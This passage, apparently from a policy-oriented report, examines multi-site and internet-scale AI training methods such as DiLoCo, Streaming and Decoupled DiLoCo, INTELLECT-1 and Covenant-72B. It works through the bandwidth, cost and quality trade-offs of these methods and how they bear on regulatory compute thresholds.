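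1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 24 milliseconds of signal delay ≈ 0.22 seconds

The 24 milliseconds is the time light takes to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Switches add a negligible delay for a few dozen sites. If computation stopped during every exchange, the run would take up to five days longer. In practice, the sites could keep computing during part of the exchange, which would reduce the added time.

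Links of six petabits per second would each have 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic, but they would cost little compared with AI chips. A pair of fiber strands can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Laying the fiber along the whole ring would cost about $290 million, most of it for digging, and the switches would cost another $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks more than $150 billion. Even if the network cost ten times the study's estimate, it would add less than 2% to the total.

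Under the same assumptions, the 170 strands that Microsoft's fiber could provide between Wisconsin and Atlanta would carry about 4.4 petabits per second. The real link must be slower because Microsoft has spread its fiber across the country.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The cost estimate depends most on the batch size. Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolate it from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the useful batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model whose developers published unusually full details, used at most 63 million tokens per step, about a seventeenth of the extrapolated batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, the run would need 32 million steps, one every 0.27 seconds. A 0.22-second exchange between sites at each step would then add about 80% to the training time, unless the sites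 kept computing during the exchange. More fiber would help, but the signal delay alone would still add 9%. A run with so much more data can probably use much larger batches than DeepSeek's, although Sevilla and Troynikov are extrapolating a long way.

Other difficulties are harder to quantify. The study assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips within each site. Every long link can fail, and the builders would need permits in many states. The study describes these particular power plants as unlikely to lend out so much of their capacity, and uses them only to show that power exists in roughly those places. The conclusion that such a run is technically feasible still holds, but these difficulties help explain why companies would rather avoid one.

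Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to choose the largest single sites they can get, and to link sites when they can't get more power in one place. For totals above 10 gigawatts, they expect networks of sites that range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Microsoft's actions since then fit this forecast well, as it has linked its sites and is also making the Wisconsin campus much larger. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 that campus alone will have nearly half the computing capacity of the study's whole network, partly because of better chips.

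### The average site and the 10^20 line

Ten gigawatts over 23 sites comes to about 435 megawatts per site. The study allows 196 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, and counts each rack at 3.6 × 10^17 OP/s:

435 MW ÷ 196 kW ≈ 2,200 racks; 2,200 × 3.6 × 10^17 OP/s ≈ 8 × 10^20 OP/s

The average site's computing capacity is therefore eight times the threshold in the American order, or four times if officials count capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. Microsoft has already built a site of about this size in Atlanta. Subtracting cooling from the average site's 435 megawatts leaves about 322 for the computing hardware, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates for the first two Atlanta buildings.

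| Site | Peak in 8-bit arithmetic (OP/s) | Multiple of 10^20, 8-bit | Multiple of 10^20, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, 2026 | 15.2 × 10^20 | 15 | 7.6 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2026 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Goodyear, Arizona, 2026 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Average site in the 10-gigawatt study | 8.0 × 10^20 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Smallest site in the study (307 megawatts) | 5.6 × 10^20 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

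Each of these sites would have been reportable on its own. Atlanta alone could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days at 30% utilization. Companies link sites of this size to get more computing power than one site can provide, and linking them does not hide any of them from a government that counts each site separately.

To keep every site under 10^20 OP/s, the developer of the 10-gigawatt run would have to divide it among about 184 sites of 54 megawatts, or 92 sites of 109 megawatts if officials counted in 16-bit arithmetic. The network would then become a serious problem, because each site on the ring has to send the full update to its two neighbors at 6 petabits per second each, no matter how few chips it has. A 54-megawatt site has about 278 racks, whose network ports can send only 8 petabits per second in total, while the two links need 12. Separate devices could take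 over half the load, but this would require more equipment and leave little capacity for traffic inside the site. In a footnote about networks of more than a thousand sites, the study describes little advantage in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them". A developer trying to conceal its data centers would do better with low-communication training, which needs far less fiber.

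## Google's DiLoCo methods and training over ordinary links

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, needs little bandwidth between sites because each site trains alone for many steps before exchanging anything with the others. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. In April 2026 Google announced that it had used the newest version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links that carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google says data centers can reach roughly that speed over existing internet connections, without dedicated fiber like that between Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

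### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted federated learning, which developers use to train a shared model on many phones or other devices without collecting the data in one place. At the start of a run, every site gets a copy of the same model and its own share of the training data. The sites then repeat a round of four steps, in which θ₀ is the full set of shared model parameters at the start of the round and M is the number of replicas.

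1. Each replica trains alone for H steps in the ordinary way. In Google's main tests H has ranged from 24 to 500.
2. Each replica calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began. For replica m, the change is Δₘ = θ₀ − θₘ.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) ÷ M.
4. An "outer optimizer" uses the average to update the shared model, θ′ = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ), and every replica starts the next round from θ′.

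An optimizer is a rule for turning a suggested change into an actual update. The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ₀, which makes the new model the plain average of the replicas. DiLoCo uses a rule called Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of earlier changes:

v′ = 0.9 × v + Δ

θ′ = θ₀ − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v′)

The number η sets the size of the update. Suppose η is 0.4, and one parameter starts the first round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average change is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92, while momentum moves it only to about 0.94. If later rounds keep changing the parameter in the same direction, v grows, and the updates become up to four times the average change. If they change it in different directions, the changes largely cancel out.

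The replicas diverge during the H steps, so the averaged model differs from the one ordinary training would have produced. Only experiments can show whether it performs as well.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, made eight copies, and trained these for 128 rounds of 500 steps, synchronizing them after each round. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same compute and data but 500 times as much communication. A single replica trained for eight times as many steps did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. These results started the field, but Llama 3 is 2,700 times larger than the model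 in the test.

### A worked example with 100 billion parameters

Take a model of 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes (16 bits) each, which a developer trains at two sites with 5 seconds per step. In one exchange, each site sends

100 billion × 16 bits = 1,600 gigabits

If the sites exchange updates at every step, each must send 1,600 gigabits every 5 seconds, or 320 Gbit/s. Exchanging updates every 100 steps gives them 500 seconds, so an average of 3.2 Gbit/s is enough. The first speed is just above the 300 Gbit/s that the 2024 US proposal required for machines to count as one cluster, and the second is about 1% of that threshold.

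However, the average understates the bandwidth the original DiLoCo needs, because its replicas stop training during the exchange. On a 3.2 Gbit/s link, they would train for 500 seconds and then wait for 500 seconds. To wait only 5% of the time, they would have to finish the exchange in about 26 seconds, which requires a link of about 60 Gbit/s.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found the same problem when they simulated training a model the size of Llama 3. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed a 324 Gbit/s link and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gbit/s, so synchronizing a hundred times less often cut the required link speed only about tenfold.

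### Streaming DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of the waiting. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized one fragment at a time. Each fragment still went H steps between synchronizations, but the traffic was spread over time instead of sent all at once. The replicas kept training while a fragment was in transit and blended in the result when it arrived. They also rounded each number they sent to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the approximate size.

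In the 100-billion-parameter example, a model with 108 layers has 36 fragments of about 44 gigabits each. With H = 100, a site sends one fragment every 14 seconds. At 3.2 Gbit/s, each transfer takes the full 14 seconds, or about three training steps. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, and found that even a delay of ten steps raised the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) by less than 0.2%. If the site sends 4-bit numbers, 0.8 Gbit/s is enough.

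The fragments also seem to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, published in June 2026, reports an attempt to reproduce the overlap without the fragments on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply and did not recover, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

With the full method, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas. It reached the same loss as ordinary training, 2.45, while the replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing less often cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers cut it by a further factor of 4. They trained the models and measured their losses, but simulated the effect of slow links. In the simulation, the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared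 with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. Models of up to 100 billion parameters would need 1 to 5 Gbit/s, compared with 100 to 300 Gbit/s for ordinary training, though the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters.

### More chips need a faster link

All these figures depend on how long a step takes, which depends on the number of chips. Charles and colleagues assumed 26 seconds per step for their Llama 3-sized model, but Meta's chips took about six seconds. At Meta's pace, the sites would need links about four times as fast.

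A short calculation makes the relationship clear. Each training step takes about six operations per parameter per token, and each exchange contains one number per parameter. When the second quantity is divided by the time the first one takes, the size of the model cancels out:

link speed = bits per number × useful OP/s ÷ (6 × tokens per step × H)

This is the average speed between two sites, assuming they can send data continuously, as in Streaming DiLoCo. With eight sites in a ring, each link must carry 1.75 times as much data. The speed depends on the computing power of the whole run, which is also what a site threshold is meant to limit. With 16 million tokens per step, as for Llama 3, the 5-second step in the example requires about 4,800 H100s at 40% utilization. A developer with ten times as many chips needs a link ten times as fast, unless it also increases the tokens per step or synchronizes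 less often.

The company in the earlier example has two sites of 0.9 × 10^20 OP/s, each just under the threshold in the American order. At 40% utilization, the two sites together perform 7.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second.

| Tokens per step | Steps between synchronizations (H) | Bits per number | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (Llama 3) | 1 | 16 | 12,000 Gbit/s |
| 16 million | 100 | 16 | 120 Gbit/s |
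| 16 million | 100 | 4 | 30 Gbit/s |
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 100 | 4 | 7.6 Gbit/s |
| 63 million | 500 | 4 | 1.5 Gbit/s |

With low-communication training, the company could stay well below 300 Gbit/s in every case. To use a link of only a few gigabits per second, it would have to combine large batches, long rounds between synchronizations and fewer bits per number, and nobody has published a test of that combination at this scale. The company may not need such a slow link, because with 91,000 chips at each of two sites it can afford a 100 Gbit/s line.

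The table is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. That makes each training step faster, but the sites still have to synchronize every parameter, so the required link speed is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For a model like Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, the ratio is 29, and the last two rows of the table become about 220 and 44 Gbit/s.

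### How the loss depends on model size and replicas

Charles and colleagues measured how infrequent synchronization affects model quality. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and using DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination they searched for the best learning rate and batch size. In the 2023 test, every additional replica had brought its own data and compute. Here the total training data stayed fixed at 20 tokens per parameter, so more replicas meant a smaller share for each. This is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding how many sites to divide a fixed number of chips among.

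They summarized the results for DiLoCo in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of replicas M:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

According to this formula, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 6.6%, and doubling the replicas raises it by 0.8%. To make up for twice as many replicas, a developer would need a model about 8.5% larger. If the training data grows in proportion, training takes about 18% more compute.

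The formula assumes that replicas cost the same at every model size. The measurements show that they cost less in larger models:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

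The percentages are differences in loss from ordinary data parallelism, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better. It can do better because the outer optimizer helps by itself. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, also had a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every size.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale. That is true up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas the improvement seems to stop there. Their fitted curve for four replicas predicts a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but the measured loss was slightly higher, possibly because they used predicted settings at the two largest sizes instead of searching for the best ones. The joint formula above also predicts a loss 3% to 5% too low at 10 billion parameters, an error at least ten times as large as the differences between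 the methods. The measurements are good evidence that using two or four replicas barely raises the loss at 10 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about eight replicas of a model a hundred times larger.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken or slow site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) removed this requirement. Each replica, called a learner, trains at its own speed, while a central program called the syncer keeps the shared copy of the model. The syncer does little arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors.

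After each step, a learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, which was one in most of the tests. It then allows a short grace period for others to catch up, collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges the versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. Learners keep training throughout and overwrite their own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives. A learner returning after a long absence first copies the whole model from another learner.

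The syncer gives more weight to learners that have done more work:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The team also changed how it merges the learners' updates. It found that the updates point in almost unrelated directions, so with M learners their average is only about 1/√M as long as each update, or a quarter as long with 16 learners. The team therefore averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, except in the layer that converts tokens into numbers.

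The grace period kept the chips busy without lowering the model's score. The team trained a model of 2 billion parameters on eight learners with two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the model averaged 54.4 on a group of text benchmarks, and the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were always busy, but the score fell to 51.4. With the grace period, the chips were always busy and the score was 55.3.

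Sites can also join a run for only part of its length. In another test, the team started with four learners and used up to 16 whenever extra chips were assumed to be free, as they might be at night. The run took 38% less time, with about the same scores.

### What Google ran and what it simulated

The largest test of quality trained a 5-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, on a trillion tokens of text and image data. With eight learners and no hardware failures, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. These differences are probably noise, since individual benchmarks differed by up to two or three points in both directions. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters also did about as well as with ordinary training, averaging 67.9 on text compared with 68.4.

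The team then repeated the 5-billion-parameter run while simulating chip failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. Google used only thousands of chips for the real run. The team generated a schedule of failures for the simulated cluster and, for each failure, removed a corresponding part of the real run's data. The text average of 69.8 was therefore measured on a model that was actually trained with these data losses.

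The time lost to failures, however, was simulated. In the simulation, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% with ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, gives 27% for ordinary training, but that figure is for a system that can't continue with fewer chips when some fail, so 58% is the better comparison.

The most widely quoted figure, 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training, also comes from a simulation. The simulation assumes a model of 5 billion parameters, eight data centers, one second per step, 4-bit numbers and chips that compute 95% of the time. With 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s.

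Even 0.84 Gbit/s looks somewhat too low. Five billion parameters at 4 bits each are 20 gigabits, and the method sends all of them every 24 steps. Over a ring of eight sites, that averages about 1.5 Gbit/s. The simulator seems to give each fragment the whole link for almost two steps, although the next fragment starts after one step. The correction hardly matters to a regulator, because 1.5 Gbit/s is still less than 1% of the bandwidth ordinary training needs.

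In the run with 12 billion parameters, by contrast, Google trained over real distances, with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. They trained about as fast as eight learners in one data center, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. Most of that difference arises because ordinary training sends the whole model at every step, while Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run in the ordinary way would reserve more bandwidth. The results for this run cover only speed, so the evidence that quality holds up comes from the other tests.

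### Tests since April 2026

Later tests by other groups are smaller, and not all of them went as well. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes a DiLoCo run on three supercomputers with different hardware, network connections and job queues. With 1,000 steps between synchronizations, communication took up only 6% of the time. But after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training at one site. Its loss was about 6% higher, a gap twenty times as large as the one Charles and colleagues measured with four replicas at 10 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the benefit of training across sites is for now "operational rather than competitive", in that it lets researchers combine small amounts of computing time that they could not otherwise use together.

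A small model and a short run may explain much of the gap, because DiLoCo does worst on small models. Making the method work may also take experience. The Decoupled DiLoCo team mentions that Acker and colleagues tried their own version in 2025 and got a worse model than ordinary training gave them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise describes lower quality in the merging step as a tradeoff for DiLoCo's savings. *GeoMesh* (2026), which balances the work between unequal sites and compresses their updates, reports its main results for models of 150 to 500 million parameters, with a single run for each configuration.

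Rounding the numbers further may not gain much more. In the Decoupled DiLoCo team's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites exchanging updates over a long fiber link. A tiny network of 22,000 parameters, trained to the end, needed 5 bits per number. A 70-million-parameter language model managed with one bit, but Reddy tested only the early part of its training. Reddy also estimates that, over 1,000 kilometers, one wavelength of light could deliver about 158 billion 5-bit numbers per second, enough for a complete update of a 100-billion-parameter model in less than a second. A fiber can carry many wavelengths at once.

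### Memory, replicas and scale

Every replica must store the whole model. For each parameter, the chips hold the parameter itself and two running averages that the ordinary optimizer uses. At 4 bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1,200 gigabytes, the memory of 15 H100s, not counting the space needed for calculations. DiLoCo adds two more numbers per parameter, the last shared value and the running total v. Streaming DiLoCo keeps these extra numbers in the servers' ordinary memory and loads one fragment at a time, so the chips need only about 2% more memory.

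This requirement rules out home computers, but not medium-sized data centers. By the same calculation, one replica of a model with 10 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of 1,500 H100s, fewer than 2% of the chips needed to reach the American order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A site that small would be slow, but a developer keeping every site below the threshold would run into other limits before it ran short of memory.

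One of these is the number of replicas. In the 2023 test, going from eight replicas to 64 multiplied the compute by eight but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. In the Decoupled DiLoCo team's tests of models with 2 billion parameters, going from eight learners to 16 left the average text score unchanged but lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce this loss. For now, the published results support splitting a run among up to about eight sites with little loss of quality, but not among hundreds. A developer with more sites could join neighboring ones with fast fiber, have each group train one replica in the ordinary way, and use DiLoCo only between the groups.

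The other limit is how far anyone has tested these methods. The table gives the training compute of Google's main comparisons, calculated at six operations per parameter per token where the papers do not state it:

| Test | Parameters | Replicas | Training compute | DiLoCo against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP | perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
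| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | loss 2.45 for both |
| Scaling laws, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | loss 0.3% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | text average 69.8 against 70.1 |

The largest of these runs used less than a thousandth of Llama 3's compute and about 1/3,300 of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a training run. Google's compute in these comparisons grew about a hundredfold in two and a half years without any sign that the method was getting worse, so a regulator would be unwise to count on it failing at the next hundredfold. Independent contributors have also used a method related to DiLoCo to train a model over the public internet that is six times the size of Google's 12-billion-parameter model.

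## Training over the public internet, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

In March 2026 the company Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that at least 70 independent participants had trained over the public internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, sixteen times as much as the largest of Google's published comparisons. At eight chips per participant, the hardware running at any one time had about 0.4% of the capacity set by the American order's cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s, so the run would have stayed far below the threshold even if officials had added all the sites together.

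### INTELLECT-1

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect showed that decentralized training could work for a model of useful size. Between October 10 and November 22, it trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each, and up to 14 servers in five countries worked at once. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis alongside contributors who gave only a username.

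Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers and 100 steps between synchronizations. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates over links of 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange typically took 103 seconds, so the chips spent 96% of their time computing. When the servers were spread over three continents, it typically took 469 seconds, and the share fell to 83%.

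The company chose its contributors in advance and trusted them to do the work honestly. Its software checked only that their servers were still connected. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any that stayed silent for six seconds. Contributors could come and go, but when four of twelve servers disconnected at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores 25%. Meta's first Llama models, trained in the ordinary way on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored about six points below the smaller Llama. These results are slightly disappointing for a model of its size, though the models were also trained on different data.

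### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

Covenant AI needed to send much less data per parameter, because its model was seven times larger and it wanted participants with ordinary connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a relative of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, in which the participants, or peers, synchronize every 30 steps. Each peer divides its changes to the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for the approximate size of a change and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduces the data by a factor of

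(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The peer stores what it leaves out, shrinks it by 5% and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep moving a parameter in one direction eventually get sent. An update for the whole model takes about 2 gigabytes instead of 291.

Lidin and colleagues report that peers spent 94.5% of the time computing, with 20 minutes of training per round and an average of 70 seconds for everything else. They give the links as at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which look too low for this. With 20 peers, each has to download 19 updates of 16 gigabits, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and the upload would take more than two. That would cut the share of time spent computing to about 60%. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight chips, or if they were really in megabytes.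 Either way, the links were far slower than the 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 American proposal.

### Who took part, and who checked them

Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips. A server like that rents for about $50 an hour and few people have one at home, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. On average, 24 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. Because of the surplus, another peer could immediately replace one that left.

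The peers found one another through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Paying strangers for updates invites cheating, so Covenant AI used a program called Gauntlet to decide which updates to accept:

1. A validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small sample of data. It tests only some peers each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them.
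2. It compares the improvement on the data assigned to that peer with the improvement on other data. A peer that copied somebody else's update, or trained on the wrong data, tends to do no better on its own share, and it loses points if it does worse.
3. It scales the accepted updates to a similar size, so that no single peer can dominate the average.

These checks establish that an update is useful. They don't establish who sent it, where the chips are or how many the sender used.

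Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one cluster. It scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, below their 84.3% and 82.9%. It used less compute than either, but it was also trained on newer and probably better data, and a short final phase on selected material raised its MMLU score by almost five points. No one has trained the same model on the same data in one data center, so the performance lost by using 20 replicas instead of Google's eight is still unknown. The scores do show that the method produced a competent model at this size. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, compares it to models from 2023 or 2024.

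### Larger plans since March 2026

As of December 2026, Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest completed run of its kind by training compute. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April after a dispute over who controlled the network, and according to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted the project from its public code under the name Teutonic. They announced a successor run with a trillion parameters for May, but TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, reported on a model with one billion parameters and later one with 24 billion, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a model with 10 billion.

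The AI company Macrocosmos briefly trained a larger model than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion parameters. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls this the largest pre-training run over the open internet, which is true by parameter count. But Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, and used less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. It also rented all 48 chips itself, in five American data centers, so this was multi-site training by one company.

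In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant must hold the entire model, which is why Covenant AI asked for such expensive servers. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos instead gave each participant a group of layers that fitted on a single A100, a chip that rents for $1.25 an hour. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, so Macrocosmos compressed these 64-fold, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. It reports about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one data center. The startup Pluralis also split its model between participants, training 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Splitting the model therefore makes memory less of a barrier to using home computers than it is with DiLoCo, although both results come from small runs.

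The table compares these runs with the European and American thresholds for training runs. It includes Consilience, a model from the startup Nous Research that scored 24.2% on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, which is no better than guessing.

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | Training compute | Times smaller than 10^25 FLOP | Times smaller than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved contributors | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 | 1,700 |
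| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 | 210 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Nobody else | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 15,000 | 150,000 |

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

All of these runs were pre-training. Reinforcement learning puts much less load on the network because, as in the arrangement described for Fairwater, the computers that generate answers send back only text. They also don't need to communicate with one another, so a developer can spread answer generation, usually the largest part of the work, over many small sites.

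Prime Intellect used this in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing open model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the project as the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a model of 32 billion parameters. Volunteers generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted central cluster used both the correct and incorrect answers to adjust the parameters. The cluster then sent the new model, 62 gigabytes, to all the volunteers in about 14 minutes. The answers sent back in each step would have totaled only about half a gigabyte of text, even if all 4,096 had reached the maximum length of 32,000 tokens.

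The volunteers generated answers with a model two or more steps old instead of waiting for each new version. In a test on a small model, a lag of up to four steps did no harm. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as adjusting the model, so more than 80% of the run's compute was outside the central cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to rise, because a model needs more attempts at harder problems to produce an answer worth learning from.

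The volunteers' work is also easier to check. A volunteer might save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. For every 32 tokens, the software records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A validator with the correct model can reproduce this fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the volunteer generated the text. The system also assigned the problems so that volunteers couldn't pick easy ones, and it expelled those who failed a check.

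It is disputed whether INTELLECT-2 was better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Prime Intellect reports that INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. It gained 1.7 points on a programming test and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, but add that the cause may be reinforcement learning methods in general rather than the use of volunteers. Prime Intellect attributes the small gains to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but with gains this small and disputed, it does little to show that the result was worth the effort.

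Prime Intellect has since used volunteers to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. Epoch AI notes that the company went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger reinforcement learning run. Prime Intellect was the company best equipped to spread that work over the internet, but it evidently found a central cluster easier.

The 4.5-to-1 ratio is a problem for a site threshold even when one company runs everything. A developer could keep the cluster that adjusts the model just under 10^20 OP/s and use several times that capacity at small sites elsewhere to generate answers. It could also skip pre-training by starting from an open model, as Prime Intellect did.

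### How fast the gap is closing

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest runs overall. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade because the projects would struggle to attract enough chips.

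Legal thresholds are fixed while the frontier moves, so decentralized runs could reach the thresholds much sooner than the frontier. If their training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a run would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came 16 months later, a growth rate of a little under 5-fold a year. At that rate, a run would pass the two thresholds in early 2028 and summer 2029. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the later dates seem more likely because nobody has beaten Covenant-72B in the nine months since its release.

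The number of chips required gives a better sense of the difficulty. In each round, a full group of 20 Covenant peers processed about 236 million tokens:

6 × 72.7 billion × 236 million ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^16 useful OP/s

At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take four years and one of 10^26 FLOP about forty. (Epoch AI puts the same network's speed at 9 × 10^17 OP/s, but 160 B200s could not reach that at full speed even in 8-bit arithmetic.) To finish in 100 days, a project would need about 290 such peers for 10^25 FLOP, and 2,900 peers, or some 23,000 chips, for 10^26. It would probably need more, because results get worse as the number of replicas grows. Epoch AI extrapolates from Google's tests that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

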